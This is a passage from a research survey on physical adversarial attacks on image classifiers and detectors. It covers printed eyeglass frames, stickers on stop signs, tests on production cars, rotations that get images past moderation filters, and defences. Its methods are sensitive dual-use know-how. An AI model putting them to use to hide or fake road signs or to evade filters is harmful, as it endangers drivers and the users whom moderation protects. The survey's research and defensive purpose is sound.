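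Some colours in an image file have no printed equivalent. Sharif and colleagues printed a large palette, photographed it, and reduced the result to 30 colours that their printer could reproduce. They then gave every colour c a non-printability score:

NPS(c) = |c − p₁| × |c − p₂| × … × |c − p₃₀|

where p₁ to p₃₀ are the printable colours. If a printer could manage only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 would score 0. A pixel of 0.52 would score 0.42 × 0.02 × 0.38, or about 0.003, and a pure white pixel 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.045. The attack adds up the scores of all the pixels and includes the total in its loss, which pushes the pattern towards colours the printer can produce. Sharif and colleagues also recorded which colour came out when they requested another, so that they could correct for the printer's errors.

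Cameras record sharp differences between neighbouring pixels poorly. A second term in the loss, total variation, sums the differences between each pixel and its neighbours, so lowering it makes the pattern smoother.

The camera's position and angle change the patch's size and shape in the image. Doubling the distance halves the patch's width, and tilting the camera sideways rotates it. Seen from 60 degrees to one side, a flat patch appears half as wide, because cos 60° is 0.5. An affine transformation can reproduce these effects, but not perspective, which makes the nearer edge of a patch look larger than the farther one. Distance also removes fine detail, because a sign that is 64 pixels wide from 5 feet away is only 8 pixels wide from 40 feet.

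### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues printed their patterns on the front of broad eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. A printed pair cost about $0.22. They optimised each pattern over a set of photographs of its wearer. At every step they moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses don't always sit in exactly the same place.

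Three of the researchers wore the glasses. They attacked two networks whose weights they knew in full, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. Each wearer tried to avoid recognition ("dodging") and to pass for a randomly chosen target. The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs for each attempt. Because a real system might accept only matches above some confidence level, they also counted how often the impersonation passed a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one.

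| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to fool the smaller network. He was the only person in its training photographs who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network learned to associate glasses with him.

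The wearers had no glasses on in the comparison photographs, so the dodging rates include any effect ordinary glasses would have had. Ordinary glasses are much less likely to explain impersonation, since they would have to make the wearer look like one particular person.

The conditions also favoured the attackers. They stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. The recognition software applied an affine transformation to bring each photographed face into a standard position, which removed much of the remaining variation. These conditions are closer to those of an indoor door camera than a street surveillance camera.

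### Lu and colleagues' objection

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would defeat printed attacks. A car's camera captures a stop sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. If the pattern works from only a few of them, the car can still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over its video frames.

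Lu and colleagues tested printed attacks on YOLO, an object detector. Unlike a classifier, a detector draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. They altered photographs of 100 stop signs with ordinary pixel attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by their iterative attack. From a metre and a half, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

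The result at the longer distance is weak evidence, because YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too. But Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running in the car. YOLO detected the altered signs about as well as the unaltered prints. In one case it labelled an altered sign a sports ball for two frames and then identified it correctly.

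Another set of printed signs, with coarser patterns, fooled YOLO more often from a metre and a half than from half a metre. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at a particular distance, and asked whether anyone could make one that worked from most viewpoints.

Athalye (2017) answered Lu and colleagues about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post published by OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. One picture of a cat, altered so that a classifier would label it a desktop computer, was labelled "tabby cat" again when he enlarged it by 0.2%. But the attacks they had tried were not designed to survive such changes. When Athalye optimised the picture over random scales, rotations, shifts and noise, the result fooled the classifier under all of them. This method is called expectation over transformation, and Brown and colleagues later used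 it for their patch.

### The 3D-printed turtle

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, then applied the method to solid objects, changing only an object's surface colours, not its shape. For any given camera position, each pixel in a picture of the object is a weighted sum of the colours at points on the surface, plus a constant, so the attacker can trace the gradient back to the surface colours, as with a pasted patch.

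The random conditions covered every orientation of the object, lighting from half to twice the normal brightness, errors of up to 30% in each colour channel, and camera noise. The range of colour errors was wide because colours varied between 3D prints. Sharif and colleagues had restricted their patterns to printable colours, but Athalye and colleagues looked for a pattern that would work even if the colours came out wrong.

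They printed a turtle that they wanted the classifier to label a rifle, and a baseball that they wanted it to label an espresso. They then walked around each object, taking 100 photographs:

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier, Inception v3, correctly labelled every photograph of the unaltered prints, so neither the printing nor the objects' shape explains the errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target label, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle.

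These results answer the objection about angles but not the one about distance. The simulated camera was between 2.5 and 3 units from the object, so the farthest position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. For a car whose camera first captures a sign from 250 feet and passes it at 10 feet, that ratio is 25. The turtle also isn't a patch, since the attacker recoloured its entire surface and had to supply the object.

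### A sticker beside a banana

Brown and colleagues printed their toaster patch on a standard colour printer and put it on a table next to a banana. Without the patch, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of the table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch, it gave "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the five networks they used to build the patch, so this was a white-box attack.

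"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) illustrates the printed attack with photographs and a video but gives no success rate, so the test shows only that a printed patch can work. The paper advises readers who print the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. The patch also worked on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown et al. did not restrict the patch to printable colours, and suggest that this may be why it did worse in print than in their digital transfer tests.

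### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked real road signs over a much wider range of distances. They could alter only the sign, since the background changes as a car moves. To find the best places for stickers, they first computed an attack that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty for changing many pixels. The areas it still changed were the most vulnerable. They then computed a second attack limited to those areas, using shapes that resembled graffiti or abstract art.

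The loss included the non-printability score and averaged over many views of the sign. Some were computer-generated variations and others were real photographs from different distances and angles, because Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation alone could miss physical effects.

"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" reports tests of altered road signs from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. The attacks were meant to make a classifier trained on US signs label a stop sign as a speed limit of 45, and one trained mainly on German signs label it as a speed limit of 80. Some of the signs were also filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, and every tenth frame was classified.

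| Attack | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. When the abstract stickers were photographed from 5 feet away and 45 degrees to one side, the US classifier gave their target class a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The failures were also hard to predict. From 10 feet, the stickers fooled the German classifier from straight ahead and at 30 degrees, but not at 15 degrees.

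### Why a detector is harder to fool

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that they had run two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' own pictures and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

Their explanation is that Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each photograph closely around the sign and resized it before classifying it. This makes a distant sign as large as a near one, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern may appear off-centre, at a different scale and with some background around it. A patch therefore has to withstand shifts and scaling from the software as well as from the camera.

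Eykholt and colleagues tested part of this explanation by cropping less precisely. The abstract stickers then produced the target label in 70% of cases on the US classifier and 60% on the German one, down from 100% and 80% in the fixed-position test. But the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases. Imprecise cropping therefore made the attack less controllable but didn't stop it, so it can't be the whole reason the detectors still recognized the signs. The stickers had also been built for two small sign classifiers, so Lu and colleagues were in effect testing whether they transferred to much larger networks with a different task.

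Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a printed attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune. Within two months, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported the first successful attacks. Eykholt and colleagues also extended their own method to YOLO.

### One patch from many viewpoints

None of these tests shows where a patch stops working, because taking photographs from hundreds of positions is slow. In *AdvScene* (May 2026), Yuan and Zhang developed a way to do most of this by computer. They photograph a real scene from many sides and use Gaussian splatting to reconstruct it in three dimensions as a cloud of small coloured blobs. They then compute a patch for one viewpoint, attach it to the object's surface in the reconstruction and generate pictures from other viewpoints. The patch stays the same, as a real sticker would.

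To check the method, they printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each. The target was a vision transformer that classified the images. For every photograph they generated a matching picture from the reconstruction. They also tried the usual digital shortcut, in which a program warps a flat patch to suit the viewpoint and pastes it into the image. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label:

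| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
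| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

At close range and a steep angle, the printed patches almost never worked, while the pasted ones succeeded 60% of the time. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch can keep its front-facing appearance when a printed one would look narrow and distorted. The overall averages differ by only 6 points because pasting overestimates success from some positions and underestimates it from others. The reconstruction's average can also be misleading. It is within a point of the printed result, but beyond 3 metres the reconstruction overestimates success by about 15 points or more.

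Success rates from a few photographs are therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the camera was. With the same seven patches, a researcher who took every picture from under a metre away could report a success rate of 63%, 30% or almost zero, depending on the angle. More photographs from the same positions would make the figure more precise but no more representative. Eykholt and colleagues used 15 positions, 11 of them within 15 degrees of straight ahead. That selection may suit a sign at the end of a straight road, but it provides little evidence about one seen from a side street.

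A simple rule about angles can't correct for this either. Between 1 and 3 metres, the printed patches worked best from the steepest angles. The groups may contain different mixes of objects, so this result doesn't show that a steep angle helps.

Yuan and Zhang then generated over 2,400 views of each of 87 other scenes, 28 of them captured by Waymo's cars. Attacks usually worked best near the viewpoint for which the patch was computed. Rolling the camera had little effect because it barely changes the patch's visible area. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. In the driving scenes, moving the camera in opposite directions from the original viewpoint often had different effects, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side.

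They also found that patches optimised without random transformations had almost no effect away from the original viewpoint. Training on random crops, rotations, shifts, scales and perspective changes greatly widened the range of viewpoints at which a patch worked, up to a point, while training on blur, noise and image compression alone barely helped. These results support Athalye's reply to Lu and colleagues, but also Lu and colleagues' original point that a fixed pattern works only over a limited range.

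The non-printability score made little difference in the same comparison. But the patches were tested only in reconstructed scenes and never printed, so the test couldn't have revealed the score's main benefit. Yuan and Zhang also left out changes in weather and lighting, motion blur, and printing flaws.

### Which models the studies tested

| Study | Printed object | Model that received the photographs |
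|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | Eyeglass frames | Face classifiers |
| Athalye and colleagues | Turtle and baseball | ImageNet classifier |
| Brown and colleagues | Sticker | ImageNet classifier and a third-party app |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Posters and stickers | Road-sign and ImageNet classifiers |
| Lu and colleagues | Altered stop signs | Detector |
| Yuan and Zhang | Patches on seven objects | Classifier |

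Yuan and Zhang also tested detectors, but only on reconstructed scenes. The strongest results for printed attacks therefore come from tests on classifiers, often with the object large in the frame or cropped by hand. None of these studies attacked the sign recognition built into a production car.

### Whether people notice

The studies in the table did not measure whether people notice printed attacks, though researchers often describe these attacks as inconspicuous. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments with people could show this. Eykholt and colleagues expected passers-by to mistake their stickers for graffiti.

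Other researchers have asked people about digital images. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), Duan, Ma and colleagues made patterns that resembled stains, snow or product labels. Their 130 participants judged these images natural 80.7% of the time, against 19.0% for images with patches like Brown and colleagues'. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) reports that patches were easier to spot when they contrasted strongly with the background. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), computer science students found small patches harder to notice in larger images.

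*IAP* (2025) reports the largest difference in how often people notice patches. Its 28 participants, who had a background in machine learning, compared altered images with the originals. They identified ordinary optimised patches 94.5% of the time, but patches designed to be invisible only 4.2%. Such faint patches might not be much use in print, given the size of the errors Sharif and colleagues measured.

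The participants in these studies looked at images on purpose, and in most cases they were searching for alterations. A driver or a guard has other tasks and no original for comparison, so a printed patch could go unnoticed more often than it did in these studies.

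## Tests on commercial systems and reports from the field

Most researchers have tested patches and rotations on models they could download or train themselves. Commercial systems are harder to attack because their makers keep the weights secret and surround the model with other software.

### Altered road signs and production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of printed attacks on production cars. They presented their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, from leading US brands. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, which gave five functions to attack.

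Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because these had already hidden printed signs from models other than the ones they were computed on. RP2 is Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack, adapted to detectors. Wang and colleagues didn't know what models the cars used, so they computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Five functions, three attacks and two detectors made 30 combinations.

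The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 miles per hour, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three runs of the other two. Its overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

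| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the car that could read both kinds of sign. None of the six patterns fooled its speed-limit recognition. The attack with the best published transfer rate never worked, while the one with the worst rate did, so results on research models were a poor guide even to which attack was most likely to work on a commercial system.

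Poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the original code, but their versions did about as well as reported, or better, on the detectors used in the original papers. Map data can't explain the failures either, since no map includes temporary signs on a parking roof.

Three runs per combination is a small sample, though. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues think more runs would have changed little, because the car captures many images of the sign on each approach. But the runs for each combination used the same car and the same print in similar light, so they reveal little about other conditions. Thirty runs of each combination would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed during that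 time.

They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems too high. The figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. They named a fifth brand, which they didn't test, to keep the affected companies anonymous.

### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was protecting them from attack. To test this, they parked each car, placed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove past the sign's former position, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds, but these three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial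 memorisation.

This makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single correct detection during the approach is enough for the car to remember it. It also makes it easier to create a false sign, since the car has to be fooled only once. Suppose the approach contains m moments, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability fᵢ. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

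hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments during an approach. Hiding a sign requires success at all ten, which happens 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, while making a false sign appear requires only one success, which is almost certain. Even with a 10% chance at each moment, a false sign would appear in 65% of approaches.

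The 35% figure assumes independence. If a pattern instead works or fails for a whole approach, hiding succeeds 90% of the time. Hiding can also succeed much less often than the formula gives when the pattern's failures are concentrated at one distance. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pattern that always works in one half of the approach and never works in the other. Its average success is 50%, but it never hides a sign from a car with memory, and it always makes a false one appear.

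The number of moments also depends on the car's speed, v. It equals d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign and t is the time it needs to memorise it. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, a car gets about 13 moments at 5 miles per hour but only about two at 30. If the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment, it would succeed about 25% of the time at 5 miles per hour and 80% at 30. The slow approach on the parking roof may therefore have made these attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

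Wang and colleagues then re-examined the three attacks on research detectors. They photographed printed stop signs outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres and calculated what memory would do at speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour, for memorising times of up to a second. These are the results when the attacker knows the model:

| Attack | Average success per video frame | Calculated success against a car with memory |
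|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost every time from beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that remembers the signs it detects would have registered it. When the attacks were transferred to six other detectors, average success fell from 39.1% per frame to a calculated 12.6%.

SIB also has a version that makes false stop signs appear. It was less effective than the hiding version when judged frame by frame, but much more effective when memory was included. The figures with memory were 87.6% against 45.1% when the attacker knew the model, and 64.2% against 12.4% when the attack had to transfer. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so they did not test the kind that memory should help.

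Memory explains only part of why the attacks failed on the cars. The one car without it still recognised the stop sign under all six patterns, and two attacks defeated the stop-sign function that does have it. Some of the patterns probably didn't transfer to the cars' models, which nobody outside the companies can inspect.

### What carries over to classifiers

Sign-recognition systems in cars are detectors, which can miss an object altogether. A classifier always returns some label, so hiding a sign has no exact equivalent in an attack on a classifier. Making a car read one sign as another is closer to such an attack, but Wang and colleagues leave this to future work. They point out that success would depend on how the car handles conflicting readings. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, but an attack on a speed limit sign has to work from close up if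 later readings replace earlier ones.

The calculation for repeated looks applies to any system that combines several classifications. For example, if a filter removes a video when any sampled frame looks forbidden, the uploader has to fool the classifier on all the sampled frames. A filter for single photographs lacks this protection because it makes only one decision per upload.

### Reports on single vehicles

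Two well-known demonstrations involved Teslas. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that small stickers on the road led a Tesla on Autopilot to steer into the oncoming lane. In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera system in an older Tesla read it as 85. McAfee's test is closer to an attack on a classifier, since the camera system detected the sign but misread it.

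A report of this kind can prove that a particular combination of car and software can fail in a certain way, which is enough to justify a repair. It can't show how often the attack works or whether it works on other cars. People whose attacks fail also have less reason to publish.

A single successful test can be misleading. FTE's inventors demonstrated it on a production car whose model they didn't name, but it failed on all four cars that Wang and colleagues tested. According to Wang and colleagues, the two earlier academic studies that attacked a production car, including the FTE study, tried each attack only once.

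Surveillance cameras present a similar problem. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) reports promising results from patterns meant to disrupt recognition software, but also significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

### Rotated images sent to commercial services

Little published evidence shows how commercial image classifiers handle rotation. Three studies from 2019 tested rotation but not scaling, and the services may have changed considerably since then.

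Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, rotated 100 street photographs in steps of 3 degrees and sent every version to Google's Vision API, which returns several labels for each picture and a confidence score for each label. Small rotations removed some of the high-confidence labels, and large ones removed most of them.

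Their error measure shows how much the output changed, not how often it was wrong. It gives each original label a weight proportional to its confidence and counts the weights of lost labels as error. If a photograph's labels were "building" at 90% and "street" at 60%, the weights would be 60% and 40%, and losing "street" would count as a 40% error even if "road" replaced it. In one of their examples, the top label changed from "landmark" to "architecture", which may be equally true.

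In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai on 100 photographs of cats. They counted an attack as successful if the top label was no longer "cat". They rotated the photographs by 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees. The reported success rates, 54% for Amazon and 98% to 100% for the others, combine four kinds of change, including noise and the removal of colour, so they don't measure the effect of rotation alone. Microsoft's service had also labelled only 58 of the 100 unaltered photographs correctly, so only those 58 had a correct label for an attack to change.

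The clearest result on rotation comes from tests of pornography filters. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) rotated 250 explicit images and sent them to Google's filter and to a model that Yahoo had released. Rotations of 90 or 180 degrees barely helped images get past either filter, but diagonal rotations did help. They suggest that the training data included images rotated by right angles but not by other angles. Cropping or empty corners in the diagonally rotated images may also have contributed.

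*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) found that simple changes could get unsafe images past moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The seven transformations it tested were kinds of blur, noise and colour change, and did not include rotations.

### What real attackers do

Yuan and colleagues also documented criminals using rotation. They collected about four million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and looked for pornographic advertisements altered to evade filters. Their search program kept images that contained text or a QR code, since advertisers have to tell people where to go. It then located the people in each image and checked each one for explicit content, so that noise elsewhere in the picture mattered less. The program reported an image only if at least one of four existing filters had missed it.

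The search turned up 4,353 such images. Many combined several alterations:

| Alteration | Share of the images |
|---|---|
| Noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Colour changes | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency | 1.0% |

More than a thousand of these images were rotated, so rotation is a documented method of evasion outside the laboratory. It is harder to tell how much the rotation helped. All four filters missed 35.6% of the images, but the collection excludes any altered image that every filter caught, and the rotated images often had other alterations too.

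As in a patch attack, the advertisers placed a visible object over a small area of the image. But they used ordinary pictures, such as lips, to hide the parts a filter would look for. This is closer to Yang and colleagues' plain grey rectangles than to an optimised patch.

Yuan and colleagues found no sign of gradient-based attacks. They looked for images with almost invisible changes that had evaded all four filters, and found none. To check that their program could have caught such images, they made 200 with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the program detected 196. This is good evidence against the use of small perturbations on those two platforms, but weaker evidence against the use of optimised patches, which are visible and which the check did not include.

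The advertisers had little need for more sophisticated methods. One campaign used 1,325 images, 1,238 of them variants of a single picture, so it could continue even if filters blocked many of them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that China's strict censorship encourages this kind of evasion. In a smaller search of about 80,000 images on Twitter, they found only six examples.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

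They also examined phishing pages from a security company whose detector used deep learning. In July 2022 the detector had given uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small group they studied more closely used tricks that had been known for decades. They think an attacker will choose the easiest method that works, and that a real system usually has several layers to get past. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise observe that researchers often study models in isolation, while companies use them as parts of larger systems.

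*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews many of the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One problem it identifies is that academics carried out some of the attacks without malicious intent, in certain cases against real products. An attack of this kind on a real product shows that the product is vulnerable, but not that anyone wants to exploit it.

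None of this proves that real attackers never compute gradients. Asked whether they do, Apruzzese and colleagues answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a May 2026 paper on network intrusion, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers doing so in that field, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search. Incident databases include only attacks that someone noticed and reported. If a sticker made a car miss a stop sign once and nobody was hurt, the driver might never learn the cause.

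## Experiments with trained and filtering defences

A defender can retrain the classifier on attacked images, or add a filter that repairs each image before classification. Researchers usually test a defence on the attack that inspired it, but an attacker can switch to another attack or modify the original one to get past the defence.

### Training on small pixel changes

Adversarial training with PGD is the standard defence against small pixel changes, but it gives little protection against rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on networks trained this way. On MNIST, accuracy fell to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for a standard network. On CIFAR-10, it fell to 6.0%, compared with 2.8%, a small gain given that the training had lowered the network's accuracy on unchanged images by 12 points.

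The harm on MNIST came from shifts. When the attacker could only shift the digit, the PGD-trained network kept 34.1% accuracy and the standard network 89.8%. With only rotations, the two were almost equal, at 72.0% and 71.0%. Training on pixel changes had evidently made the network more sensitive to the digit's position, though the reason isn't clear from this experiment.

An attacker can also combine a pixel attack with a rotation or shift. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD on rotated and shifted images and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up. For instance, if a pixel attack alone lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and a rotation alone lowered it by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50.

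### Training on the worst of ten transformations

The obvious defence against rotations is to randomly rotate and shift the training images. This worked well on MNIST and fairly well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it raised accuracy under a grid-search attack only from 31.4% to 32.9% and cut accuracy on unchanged photographs by 10 percentage points.

Random training spends most of its effort on transformations that the network already handles. If a network errs on 5% of the allowed transformations of an image, a single random draw finds one of them one time in twenty, while ten draws include at least one 40% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used their worst-of-10 attack during training:

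1. Draw ten random combinations of angle and shift for a training image.
2. Run the network on all ten versions and compute each loss.
3. Keep the version with the highest loss.
4. Compute the gradient for that version only, and adjust the weights to lower its loss.

This method runs the network forwards ten times and backwards once per image, so it takes roughly six times as long as ordinary training, which runs it once in each direction. A full grid search at every step would be far slower, and gradient attacks are too unreliable to use instead.

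The second defence, voting, works on a finished network and needs no retraining:

1. Draw several random rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of the image size.
2. Apply each one to the incoming image and classify the result.
3. Output the most common label.

Voting relies on harmful angles often being scattered among harmless ones. If an attacker finds that the network mislabels a photograph rotated by 14 degrees, the defender's extra rotations spread the copies between −1 and 29 degrees, and the network may label most of those correctly.

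The table gives accuracy under grid search, with accuracy on unchanged ImageNet photographs in the last column:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 76.0% |
| Random transformations | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% | 66.0% |
| Worst of ten | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% | 76.1% |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% | 74.9% |

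Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy under attack by 21 points without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. Even with voting, the attacker could make the network misclassify more than four photographs in ten. True accuracy under attack may be lower, because the grid leaves gaps between the transformations it tests.

Voting sometimes lowers accuracy, as it did for the standard MNIST network under grid search, from 26.0% to 18.8%. One likely reason is that the defender's 15 degrees of rotation can add to the attacker's 30, so the network receives digits tilted by up to 45 degrees. Consistent with this, voting slightly lowered the accuracy of MNIST networks trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees but raised it for those trained on up to 40.

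Rotation training also depends on how the empty corners are filled. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on randomly transformed images with black corners. Under grid search, it scored 59.9% when the attacked images also had black corners, but only 40.6% when a mirror image of the picture filled them. A defence trained only on black corners therefore relies on the attacker using them too. Training on both kinds of corner gave 57.0% with black corners and 52.6% with mirrored ones.

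A defence can also change the network's design instead of its training. In a rotation-equivariant network, rotating the image rotates the internal features to match, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

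### One network against two attacks

Since each kind of training protects against its own attack, a defender might train on both. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained on small pixel changes and on the same rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues had used. For each training image, they computed both attacks and trained on whichever gave the higher loss.

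They then counted an image as correct only if the network withstood both attacks. On MNIST the combined network scored 83.8%. Two specialised networks, each tested only on its own attack, had scored 91.4% against pixel changes and 94.6% against rotations and shifts. A single network that matched both specialists would score 91.4% if its errors on the two attacks overlapped as much as possible. On CIFAR-10 the combined network scored 65.7%, while the pixel specialist had scored 71.0% against pixel changes alone.

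Both specialists were nearly useless against an attacker who could choose between the two attacks. The pixel specialist withstood both attacks on 0.2% of MNIST images and 8.7% of CIFAR-10 images, while the rotation specialist withstood both on none. Losing 5 to 8 points on one attack is therefore worthwhile for a defender who faces both.

An attacker can also blend the two attacks. Tramèr and Boneh tested blends that use part of each attack's limit, such as a rotation of up to 15 degrees with pixel changes of half the usual size. (They call these "affine attacks", but the name refers to the blending, not to affine transformations.) Blending the attacks instead of applying them separately lowered the combined network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. This is a milder test than applying both attacks at full strength, because the blend never exceeds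 half of both limits at once.

### Where a trade-off is proved

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that resistance to pixel changes and resistance to rotations conflict, but only for an artificial classification problem with two classes. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones, say 10,000. The strong feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each weak feature averages only +0.02 or −0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.

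A classifier can use either kind of feature. The sign of the strong feature gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The sign of the sum of the weak features is equally accurate, because the sum for the first class has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100.

- A pixel attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can turn each weak average from +0.02 to −0.02. The sum now averages −200, and a classifier that relies on it is right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes.
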